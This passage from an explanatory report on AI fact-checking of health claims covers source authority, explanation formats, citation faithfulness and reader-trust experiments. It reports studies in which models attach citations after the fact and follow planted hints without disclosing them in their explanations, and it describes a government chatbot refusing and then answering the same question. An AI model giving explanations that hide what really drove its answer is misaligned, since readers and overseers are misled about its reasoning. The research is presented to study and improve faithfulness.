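Restricting a chatbot's sources does not make its answers consistent either. America.gov, a US government chatbot, runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, found that it contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2020 election on the day it launched. The next morning it refused to answer when she asked the same question, calling it "political commentary", but it still answered a colleague in Arkansas. Later that day it answered her again. *US government's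 new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reported the change, and noted that the chatbot still debunked some of Trump's other claims.

Specialists gave Lotz several possible explanations, including hidden instructions, differences between the two models, stored answers and chance. Outsiders could not tell which was right without access to the configuration. Anyone testing such a service on health questions should therefore ask each one several times, on different days and from different places, and save every answer with its time and sources.

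### When countries honestly disagree

Official bodies can disagree without any of them being wrong. The UK has offered all babies a vaccine against meningitis B since 2015, whereas the US does not routinely recommend it for healthy babies. The disease is rarer in the US, and British advisers backed the programme only if the price was low enough to make it cost-effective. The claim "Healthy babies should have the meningitis B vaccine" therefore matches official advice in the UK but not in the US.

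Two national agencies may make different recommendations about a vaccine and both be right, because a recommendation combines evidence with local conditions, such as how common a disease is and what the vaccine costs. Whether a vaccine causes autism does not depend on these conditions, so if agencies disagree about a causal question like this, at least one has probably misjudged the evidence.

Official sources can also make the same recommendation for different reasons. In December 2025 the CDC's vaccine advisers stopped recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for babies whose mothers test negative. The UK also reserves the birth dose for babies at higher risk, and gives the others the vaccine from eight weeks. Retraction Watch reports that the since-retracted 2010 study appeared in a presentation at the advisers' meeting just before the decision. That doesn't show that the study changed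 any votes, but it is a reason to check the reasons for a recommendation before counting it as independent confirmation.

Language models may favour American advice because much of their medical training text is American. Bergamaschi and colleagues looked for regional differences in performance using 82 topics that *BMJ Best Practice* covers in both a US and an international edition. Software extracted the points on which the editions differ, such as the first-choice drug or the threshold for a diagnosis, and turned them into 731 patient scenarios, each with a US and an international answer. Web search improved Gemini models' adherence to the international advice by 4.2 percentage points, but they still performed much worse than when they were given the right guideline.

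These results are consistent with models defaulting to US practice, but they don't prove it, because a model can miss the international answer without giving the American one. A builder could measure this directly by counting how many answers that fail the international criteria meet the US criteria. The "international" label is also loose, since that edition draws on guidelines from several regions, including the US. A service for one country should test its system on that country's own guidelines.

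The practical remedy is to add the country to the claim. A system can sometimes infer the country from a drug name, since people in Britain say "paracetamol" and Americans say "acetaminophen", but it should show the user which country it assumed.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it would add for the CDC page | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consult several independent bodies | Paediatricians and foreign agencies that reject the new wording | Bodies may share a source or a superior |
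| Trace the page to its studies | The retracted study and the missing new research | Slow, and requires judgement |
| Show the disagreement | A warning that the agency's view is contested | Can make weak and strong evidence look equal |
| Keep archived versions | The old wording and the date it changed | Cannot show which version is right |

Consulting several bodies is the quickest of these, provided that the system doesn't count related bodies as independent sources. The CDC, its parent department and America.gov are not three independent sources, because Kennedy runs the agencies behind the chatbot's health answers. Sources outside that chain of command offer more useful comparisons. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the vaccine advocacy group Voices for Vaccines cites a 2025 World Health Organization review, which found that vaccines do not cause autism.

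The number of alternatives to the CDC is growing. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) describes paediatricians who no longer feel able to send families to the CDC, some of whom are creating their own guidance. A fact-checking system will need to check whether these new pages are based on separate reviews or copied from one another.

Tracing is the most effective way to settle a factual dispute, but few services could do it for every claim. Archives can show when it is needed. Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* cites a copy of the old page preserved by RestoredCDC, an archive of earlier CDC pages. Software that compares the two versions would find that the conclusion was reversed with no new study to explain it, which is a good reason to have a person investigate.

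A comparison of page versions has to cover meaning as well as wording. Science Feedback's *There is no evidence that vaccines cause autism* describes an earlier edit in which the CDC removed the phrase "Vaccines do not cause autism" but kept a statement that there is no link. An anti-vaccine group announced that the agency had given in, and an alert based on deleted words would also have wrongly flagged a change in the CDC's position. The CDC later restored the phrase.

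These remedies suggest an order of authority for a system to follow:

1. Decide whether the claim concerns a fact or a recommendation. For a recommendation, start with the official body in the user's country. For a fact, no country's agency has priority.

2. For a fact, rank documents by their methods. A systematic review with a stated search date should come before a web page, even a newer one from a famous agency.

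3. Give a new page credit for being recent only if it cites newer evidence that supports the change.

4. Treat bodies as one source if they share a review or answer to the same official.

5. If an official body reverses a factual claim without new evidence, hold the automatic verdict and send the claim to a clinician.

6. Report the current official position even when the verdict goes against it. Parents may need to know it because, as Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Experts and parents express concern as CDC overhauls childhood vaccine schedule* points out, changes to the federal schedule raise questions about insurance coverage and state vaccination requirements.

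A builder should also test these rules on justified reversals of advice. The change in peanut advice should pass the third rule, because a randomised trial came before it. If the rules blocked that change, they would be giving old advice more weight than good evidence.

### Who gives the builder the authority?

A system that overrides the CDC makes its builder the authority. The agency has legal duties, specialists and some accountability to elected politicians, while a software company may have none of these. A builder with strong opinions could also override sound guidance. Kennedy's department presented its own change as a correction based on the studies, so a builder's claim to have checked the evidence doesn't guarantee good judgement.

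But a builder who always defers to an official source still has to choose which country's agency to follow, which of its pages to use and what to do when official sources conflict. A system that deferred to the CDC would have refuted a link between vaccines and autism on 18 November 2025 and called it an open question two days later, with no new evidence in between.

The builder also cannot rely on public trust to choose between sources. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that 52% of respondents felt closer to the CDC's old statement on autism and 30% to the new one. The survey also found that people were more likely to accept vaccine safety guidance from the American Medical Association than from the CDC. These figures show whom people believe, but a majority can be wrong about a medical fact.

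The better reply is to limit the builder's power. The builder can publish the rules before any dispute arises, apply them to every agency and have outside clinicians decide the cases that the rules flag. For each override, the builder should publish the official statement, the studies against it and the name of the person who approved it, so that anyone, including the agency, can challenge it. The builder still chooses the clinicians and decides which bodies count as independent, so those choices need to be public as well.

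## Writing an explanation and testing it

Readers can only challenge a verdict if they can see the evidence behind it. If a system labels the claim that capsaicin heat patches help with neck pain "refuted" without explanation, readers have nothing to check. An explanation can identify the trial behind the label, and it can help developers find out why a verdict was wrong. But a well-written explanation can still misstate the evidence or cite evidence that had no effect on the verdict.

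### Four ways to explain a verdict

Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, divide written explanations into highlights, structured explanations and free text. In fact-checking, these usually take one of four forms:

| Form | Example for the capsaicin claim | What a reader can check | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
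| Highlighted sentences | The line in the trial report stating that the patch did no better than a placebo | Whether the source contains those words | Why this line outweighs the other evidence |
| Summary of the evidence | A short account of what the trials found | Whether the overall account makes sense | Which source each statement comes from |
| Step-by-step argument | The reasons for setting aside trials on nerve pain, then the result for neck pain | Each inference | Whether the system really followed these steps |
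| Citation for each statement | The summary, with a link after every sentence | Whether each sentence matches its source | Evidence that the system left out |

Highlights are the least likely to contain errors, because software can copy them exactly, but many readers won't understand a sentence from a trial report. A summary is easier to read but harder to check. A health service can combine the two by writing a short summary that cites a passage for each sentence and shows it when the reader selects the link. For the capsaicin claim, the summary could read: "The claim is refuted for 0.1% patches and chronic neck pain. In a trial, the patch relieved pain no better than a placebo patch. A stronger 8% patch helped with nerve pain after shingles, which is a different condition."

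Software can check some of this before publication. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a program that accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has also rated at least one passage as evidence for that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This rule catches verdicts that the model's passage ratings don't support, but a verdict will still pass if the model rated a passage wrongly with high confidence.

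Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a stricter procedure. Two calls to a language model propose quotations for and against the claim, and ordinary code confirms that each quotation appears in its passage. A third call judges what each quotation shows, without information about which side it was proposed for. Code then works out the verdict from the remaining quotations. On 300 general claims, this procedure gave 166 firm verdicts, of which 78% were right, while a single call to the same small model gave 203, of which 75% were right. The gain in accuracy is small, so the main benefit is a record of quotations that a reader can follow.

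### Explanation as summarising

In 2020, Kotonya and Toni treated explanation as a summarising task. They took a BERT-based model trained to summarise news stories and fine-tuned it to write explanations from the articles about each claim. They fine-tuned one version on PUBHEALTH's health claims and the other on the same number of items on other subjects.

They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a generated text shares with a reference text, and reported it as an F1 score from 0 to 100. The health version scored 32.3 and the general version 31.4. Copying the first three sentences of the article, which needs no model, scored 29.0, only 3.3 points below the health version. Using the journalists' explanation to choose the best sentences scored 39.2.

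Word overlap is a poor measure of whether an explanation is correct. If the reference is "The patch does not work", the sentence "The patch does work" has a precision of 4/4 and a recall of 4/5, which gives an F1 score of 89 out of 100. A correct explanation in different words would score much lower. The reference explanations also vary in quality. For claims from AP and Reuters, the reference is the story's opening paragraph, which may give no reason to believe the headline.

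Newer metrics can rank models differently from older ones. When Dhaini and colleagues compared explanations for HealthFC claims, Llama 3 70B scored highest on ROUGE-1, but GPT-4o mini scored highest on G-Eval, in which a language model grades qualities such as clarity and coherence.

One of Kotonya and Toni's examples shows what a summarising model could get wrong. The false claim was that, under Obamacare, Medicare covers hospital care for patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician admits them. The journalists explained that the law contains no such requirement. The health version of the model instead described Medicare, an insurer, as admitting patients "after paying the Part B deductible". Its next sentence was "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage", although it had not mentioned an age limit. A reader could not tell from this whether the admission rule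 exists.

The general version had the lower ROUGE score overall but did better on this claim. Its explanation included the point that nothing in the law requires a primary care physician to admit these patients. But it also listed a true statement, that no rule sets an upper age limit for Medicare, under the heading "What's false".

The explanation model used the whole article, while the classifier used only five sentences, and neither used the other's output. An explanation could therefore support a different verdict from the classifier's, and it could not show what the classifier had relied on. Kotonya and Toni left the task of matching explanations to predicted verdicts for future work.

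### Three tests of coherence

Because ROUGE measured only part of an explanation's quality, Kotonya and Toni also defined three properties that a good explanation should have. In the table, C is the claim, E is the explanation, and eᵢ and eⱼ are any sentences in E. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not".

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global coherence | Every sentence entails the claim | eᵢ ⊨ C for every eᵢ in E |
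| Weak global coherence | No sentence contradicts the claim | eᵢ ⊭ ¬C for every eᵢ in E |
| Local coherence | No two sentences contradict each other | eᵢ ⊭ ¬eⱼ for every eᵢ and eⱼ in E |

The two global properties work poorly for false claims. A good explanation of a false claim contradicts it, as the journalists' sentence about Medicare does, so it fails both tests. Kotonya and Toni therefore treated the contradiction as neutral when the claim's label was "false". The explanation can then pass the weak test, which allows neutral sentences, but it still fails the strong test, which requires every sentence to entail the claim. An explanation of a false claim that passed the strong test would be a bad explanation.

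A better test would check whether the explanation's sentences, taken together, match the verdict. For a refuted claim, they should entail that the claim is false. This test also allows background sentences, which entail nothing about the claim on their own.

The table shows the percentage of explanations that had each property, according to the human raters and the three NLI models. For the NLI models, it gives the lowest and highest results.

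| Property | Journalists, human raters | Journalists, NLI | Health version, human raters | Health version, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global coherence | 76.8 | 1.3–8.7 | 60.4 | 0.6–7.6 |
| Weak global coherence | 98.4 | 75.9–87.6 | 76.8 | 76.2–89.7 |
| Local coherence | 65.6 | 52.1–55.2 | 59.3 | 60.1–64.6 |

Part of the large gap between the human and NLI results on strong coherence probably comes from testing them differently. For one question in the human survey, raters chose the label they would give the claim after reading the whole explanation, whereas the NLI models had to find entailment in every sentence.

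Kotonya and Toni conclude that NLI is a reliable substitute for human raters on the other two properties. The NLI and human percentages are fairly close, but the rankings differ. All three NLI models rated the generated explanations as more locally coherent than the journalists', while the human raters preferred the journalists'. A developer who used NLI to choose between two explanation models could therefore pick the worse one. None of the three properties measures whether an explanation is true, so one that cites an invented trial can satisfy them all.

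### Whether citations support their sentences

Citation recall measures whether the cited sources together support the whole statement, and citation precision measures whether each source helps. *MedCite* (2025) gives the example "Fruits like apples are a rich source of Vitamin C", with two citations. The first source gives partial support because it covers vitamin C in oranges, strawberries and kiwis. The second gives none because it covers only the fibre in apples. Although both are on the subject, together they do not support the statement.

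Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked citations in AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's search results. They submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and used a classifier to compare the statements in each answer with the pages cited for them. They estimate that the pages supported only 56.7% of these statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The answer included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages.

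The 56.7% includes a correction for the classifier's mistakes. In a sample of 100 statements, the classifier agreed with human coders on 81%, and most disagreements were cases where it missed real support. The estimate covers only about half of the 24,060 statements, since many had no citation or cited a page that the researchers could not retrieve. Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements. Answers with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

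A working link is weak evidence that a citation supports the statement it is attached to. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations from three language models answering biomedical research questions. Every citation led to a real record, but only 37.4% fully supported the statement, while 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The share pointing to the wrong paper depends on the grader, and was 10.6% with a second grading model.

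Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an answer's statements matched their sources and how accurate the answer was by doctors' criteria. Bad citations are therefore not a reliable sign of a bad answer, and developers need to measure citation quality and accuracy separately.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

A cited document can support a sentence without having been used to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with the answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The citation is faithful if the model took the fact from the cited document. But the model might instead have produced the answer from its training data and then looked for a document that supports it. The citation would look the same in both cases, so reading the source can't show which happened.

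A reader who wants to know whether the capsaicin patch works may need only a citation that supports the verdict. The system's builder has more reason to care whether the verdict came from the cited source. A system that answers from memory and adds citations afterwards will keep giving the old verdict when the evidence changes, and its explanations will make the problem hard to notice.

Agreement between an explanation and the system's label does not show that either is correct. Deka and Singh checked explanations that restated a verdict and found that about 97% matched the system's label, but these systems' labels were often wrong.

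Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for citations that a model attaches to an answer afterwards. A small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, then ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

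The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Some of these moves are more reasonable than they seem, because the planted words can make a passage look like real support, as they did here. An unchanged citation doesn't prove faithfulness either.

The study also shows why such tests need a control. In another version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. They had chosen the passage for that reason, so the model's citation rate for it was 100% before they added the words, and it was 79% to 90% afterwards. Without the control, the second figure could be mistaken for an effect of the planted words.

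### Removing or altering the evidence

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the cited evidence and see whether the verdict moves. In this invented example, two systems return "refuted" for the capsaicin claim and cite the neck-pain trial. The builder runs each system again with one change at a time:

| Change | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuted | Refuted |
| Remove an uncited passage on shingles | Refuted | Refuted |
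| Remove the neck-pain trial | Not enough evidence | Refuted |
| Alter the trial so that the patch beats the placebo | Supported | Refuted |

System A's verdict depends on the trial it cites. System B's verdict is right, but it would be the same whatever the trial found, so the citation does not show where the verdict came from.

Models can also give different answers to identical prompts, so each version needs several runs, and the builder should subtract the changes that happen anyway:

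effect of the evidence = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change with no edit

If the verdict changes in 8 of 10 runs with the trial removed and in 1 of 10 runs with nothing altered, the effect is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. A faithful explanation can still show a small effect. If two good trials both refute the claim, removing either one should leave the verdict unchanged, so the builder has to remove both to test the explanation.

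Pavlíček and colleagues tested four fact-checking set-ups on 300 claims, with and without the evidence that annotators had collected for each claim. When that evidence was mixed with passages written for other claims, the set-ups gave firm verdicts on 49% to 68% of the claims. When they had only the other passages, they did so on 7% to 14%. Most verdicts therefore depended on the evidence. The rest may have come from the models' memory or from a passage that happened to be relevant. The claims were not specifically about health.

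Results from medical exam questions are less encouraging. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and listed five concepts. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the jaw and palate did not. Three of the five deletions changed the answer, giving a score of 0.60.

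Correct answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A less worrying explanation is that an easy question may contain several clues to the same answer, so losing one makes no difference, while the model's answer to a hard question is so unstable that almost any edit can change it. Even with nothing deleted, the models' repeated answers to the same question agreed only 73% to 96% of the time, and the score does not subtract this variation. The 23.3% figure is better evidence that the lists of reasons are unreliable than that three quarters of the reasons are false.

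*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing one step of the reasoning changed the answer only about 10% of the time. When each question included a false hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", the models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases.

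The hint test is more informative than the deletion tests because the researchers know what changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. When they let models generate more text, the explanations mentioned hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. Their objection is a fair warning against treating every omission as deception, but a fact-checker's explanation has still failed if it omits the deciding input. Developers can run the same test by adding another organisation's verdict to the retrieved pages and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

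A system can also follow its evidence too faithfully. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about treatments, each with reports of randomised trials, and replaced the treatment's name throughout. The substitutes included made-up words, unrelated drugs, objects such as a SIM card, and poisons. The nine models tested mostly accepted the altered trials. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average.

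The questions asked what "these studies" showed, so following the studies was partly the right response. But System A, which passed the faithfulness test, might also endorse a poison if a forged trial recommended it. Faithfulness makes the choice of sources more important, because a bad source then has its full effect on the verdict.

### Checking an answer one fact at a time

Atomic fact-checking tries to correct a text before anyone reads it. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, define an atomic fact as the smallest statement that makes sense and can be checked by itself. Their example is "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". Suppose an answer adds that patients take this drug for two years after surgery, while the guideline recommends one. The system works in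 five steps:

1. GPT-4o answers the question using seven passages from cancer guidelines.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, so the use of trastuzumab and the length of treatment become separate statements.
3. For each fact, the system retrieves the seven closest passages, and the model marks the fact true or false. The search for the second fact can now find the passage on how long treatment lasts.
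4. The model rewrites false facts and checks them again, for up to three rounds. Here it would change two years to one.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

The question also counts as a source. Otherwise the model could mark a patient's age as false because no guideline mentions that patient. Searching again for each fact worked better than reusing the passages from the first step.

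Vladika and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions. One set came from real meetings of a tumour board, where specialists plan cancer patients' treatment. The answer counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Questions | Number | False facts caught | Flagged facts that were really false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 78% | 66% | 10 | 4 |
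| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| Tumour board cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 20 | 3 |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 5 | 2 |

Across all 215 questions, the system improved 41 answers and made 9 worse. On the three sets not used for tuning, it missed about half of the false facts, so a corrected answer can still contain errors. Its flags were usually right, which makes them useful for directing a human editor to doubtful sentences.

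The largest gain, on the tumour board cases, has weaker support than the others. One medically trained scientist rated those answers under supervision, while four doctors rated the answers in the prostate and breast cancer test without seeing each other's ratings. Vladika and colleagues suggest that the tumour board cases left more room for improvement because no guideline passage answered them directly.

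The paper's abstract also reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, which a different model, MedGemma 27B, achieved on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected between 0% and 50% of hallucinations, depending on the set. Hallucinations made up at most 2% of its facts, so these rates are based on very few cases.

Vladika and colleagues compared their method with self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. They used a separate benchmark in which GPT-4o graded how well answers followed medical guidelines.

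| Model | First answer | After atomic fact-checking | After self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Atomic fact-checking helped the smallest model most, so it could suit a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers. For GPT-4o, the simpler self-refine method worked better. But self-refine does not link statements to guidelines, and those links are the main reason to use atomic fact-checking for explanations.

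The links are useful but imperfect. On the prostate and breast cancer test, the system's first choice of passage was correct for 75% of facts, and its top three included the correct passage for 91.9%, so an interface could show three passages per fact. The system picks these passages to match a finished statement, so they show that a guideline supports the fact, but not what led the model to write it.

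Atomic fact-checking uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. It also checks only what the answer contains, so it misses omitted warnings and exceptions. To catch these, the builder still has to compare the answer with the full recommendation, as they do when guidance has changed.

### Who judges the explanations

Human ratings are an imperfect standard for explanations because raters often disagree. Deka and Singh asked two master's students in biotechnology to rate 100 outputs from systems tested on CARE-XAI. The students saw the claim, the reference evidence, the system's verdict and the evidence it had written, but not the correct label or the name of the model. They practised on five items and discussed their disagreements before starting.

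| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the verdict correct? | 69% | 0.265 |
| Does the reference evidence support the written evidence? | 56% | 0.391 |
| Is the written evidence useful? | 48% | 0.155 |
| Does it raise a safety concern? | 62% | 0.250 |

Where the students agreed, they judged the verdict correct in only 13 of 69 cases and the evidence at least partly supported in only 11 of 56. Deka and Singh had deliberately included many difficult and faulty outputs, so these rates don't describe the systems' normal performance.

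Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, rated the same outputs. On whether the verdict was correct, one agreed with the students' shared ratings 85.5% of the time and the other 20.3%. A judge that called every verdict correct would have agreed with them 18.8% of the time. On usefulness, both models agreed with the students' shared ratings 85.4% of the time. A good result on one question therefore does not show that a model can judge a different question, and replacing one strong model with another can reverse the result.

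Even the high figures need to be read with care, because they cover only the outputs on which the students agreed. For usefulness, they agreed on 48 of the 100, probably the easier ones. The other 52 have no agreed answer to test a model against. Deka and Singh left those disagreements unresolved. Using the model to settle them would have created an apparent standard without showing that the model's choices were right.

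Automatic scorers varied just as much. Deka and Singh used four NLI models to test whether the reference evidence entailed the evidence systems had written. One model classified 67% of cases as entailment and another only 8%, so changing the scorer could greatly change how good the same system looks.

The ratings of GPT-4o's answers before and after atomic fact-checking show a similar problem. On the 50 tuning questions, the human rater found that 10 answers had improved and 4 had become worse. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, gave the answers an average correctness score of 66 out of 100 both before and after fact-checking. Small changes in both directions may have cancelled out in the average, or the judge may have missed corrections that mattered to a specialist.

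Before using a model as a judge, a builder should have at least two clinicians independently rate a sample of explanations. If they disagree often, the builder should first make the questions more precise. For example, "Does the explanation give the dose used in the trial?" has a more definite answer than "Is this useful?" The builder can then test the judge model on each question separately and use it only for those where it agrees with the clinicians about as well as they agree with each other. Clinicians should keep rating a random sample after launch, and the builder should repeat the comparison whenever the judge model changes.

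## How verdicts and explanations affect readers

Explaining a verdict helps readers judge a claim if it makes them more likely to accept the verdict when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Most explanations researchers have tested are much better at helping readers accept right verdicts than at helping them reject wrong ones.

### Two early experiments

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to make the claims hard to check. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a GPT-3.5 verdict with an explanation, both, or two GPT-3.5 explanations that argued opposite sides.

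The table separates the claims by whether the single explanation gave the right verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They spent about one minute on each claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who caught an error most often noticed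 that the explanation contradicted itself.

The model was right on 78% of the claims, so anyone who copied all its verdicts would have scored slightly higher than the people who read its explanations.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a larger experiment with 2,159 US adults and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. They saw no fact-check, one from ChatGPT, a button that revealed the ChatGPT check, or one written by people. The main measure was discernment:

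discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 percentage points. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and didn't significantly change what people were willing to share.

ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 true headlines false, and belief in those fell by 12.8 points. It gave uncertain answers on the other 13 true headlines and the other 2 false ones. Belief in those 2 false headlines rose by 9.1 points, but two headlines are weak evidence that uncertain answers make people believe false news.

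With so many poor verdicts, the experiment can't show that readers reject fact-checks because a machine wrote them. Chae and Tewksbury (2024) tested that directly in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, which reports three experiments with 3,978 people. Even when readers knew AI had been involved, fact-checks helped them tell true claims from false ones.

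### What an explanation has to achieve

Suppose a system gives the right verdict on 85% of claims, all of them either true or false. Readers follow it 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise choose the opposite answer. Their accuracy is:

reader accuracy = 0.85 × share of right verdicts followed + 0.15 × share of wrong verdicts rejected

This gives 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.78. Readers who always followed the system would score 0.85, so these readers lose seven percentage points by using their own judgement. The table adds two invented explanations.

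| | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts rejected | Reader accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 90% | 10% | 78.0% |
| Always following the verdict | 100% | 0% | 85.0% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 5% | 81.5% |
| Informative explanation | 95% | 40% | 86.8% |

The persuasive explanation makes readers more likely to accept both right and wrong verdicts. It raises their accuracy by 3.5 points but halves the number of wrong verdicts they catch, so it would look like a success in an experiment that reported only average accuracy. If readers shown an explanation accept 95% of right verdicts, they must reject more than 28% of wrong ones to be more accurate than readers who accept every verdict. If they accept only 90% of right verdicts, they need to reject more than 57% of wrong ones.

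In Si and colleagues' experiment, replacing one explanation with two, one arguing for the claim and one against it, lowered readers' accuracy by 14 points where the model was right and raised it by 21 points where the model was wrong. At those rates, presenting both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right less than 60% of the time.

This calculation weights all mistakes equally. For dangerous claims, a service could reasonably accept lower average accuracy if its readers caught more of the wrong verdicts.

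### Citations, evidence and opposing arguments

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with its help. The benefit and the danger both depended on citations:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
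|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: took the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians had rated whether each answer had support, so the questions in the two columns may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty. The second row is still a concern for health fact-checking, because a system that faithfully follows an outdated guideline produces this same combination of a wrong answer and a citation that supports it.

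*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when readers can open the evidence on the same page. 208 people were given eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with a model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read one of the model's uncertainty, and a third read neither. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

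Participants followed 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. They reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people opened links to sources in earlier studies that the paper cites. Easy access probably explains part of the difference, but these participants were also paid to judge the claims.

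Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Reading less saves time when an explanation is accurate, but fewer people then see the passage that would show that an explanation is wrong.

The experiment did not test how well people judge the reliability of sources, which is one of the hardest parts of judging health evidence. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to consider all the documents reasonably reliable. Some participants then treated statistics as a sign of quality without knowing where the numbers came from, even though a supplement seller can also supply statistics.

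Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, returned to opposing arguments. They gave 125 people difficult exam problems in science and mathematics, with model answers that were right half the time. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. A one-sided explanation raised both figures, to 75% and 58%. With arguments for and against, people accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. (The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy.)

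This pattern favours showing both sides, but the gap between 58% and 47% could be due to chance, because each condition had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them. Also, exam problems have one correct answer, whereas a health claim may have good evidence on both sides.

### Changing minds about vaccines

Most experiments on health claims test persuasion, meaning whether a message changes what people believe or intend to do. A message can persuade people without helping them recognise an error.

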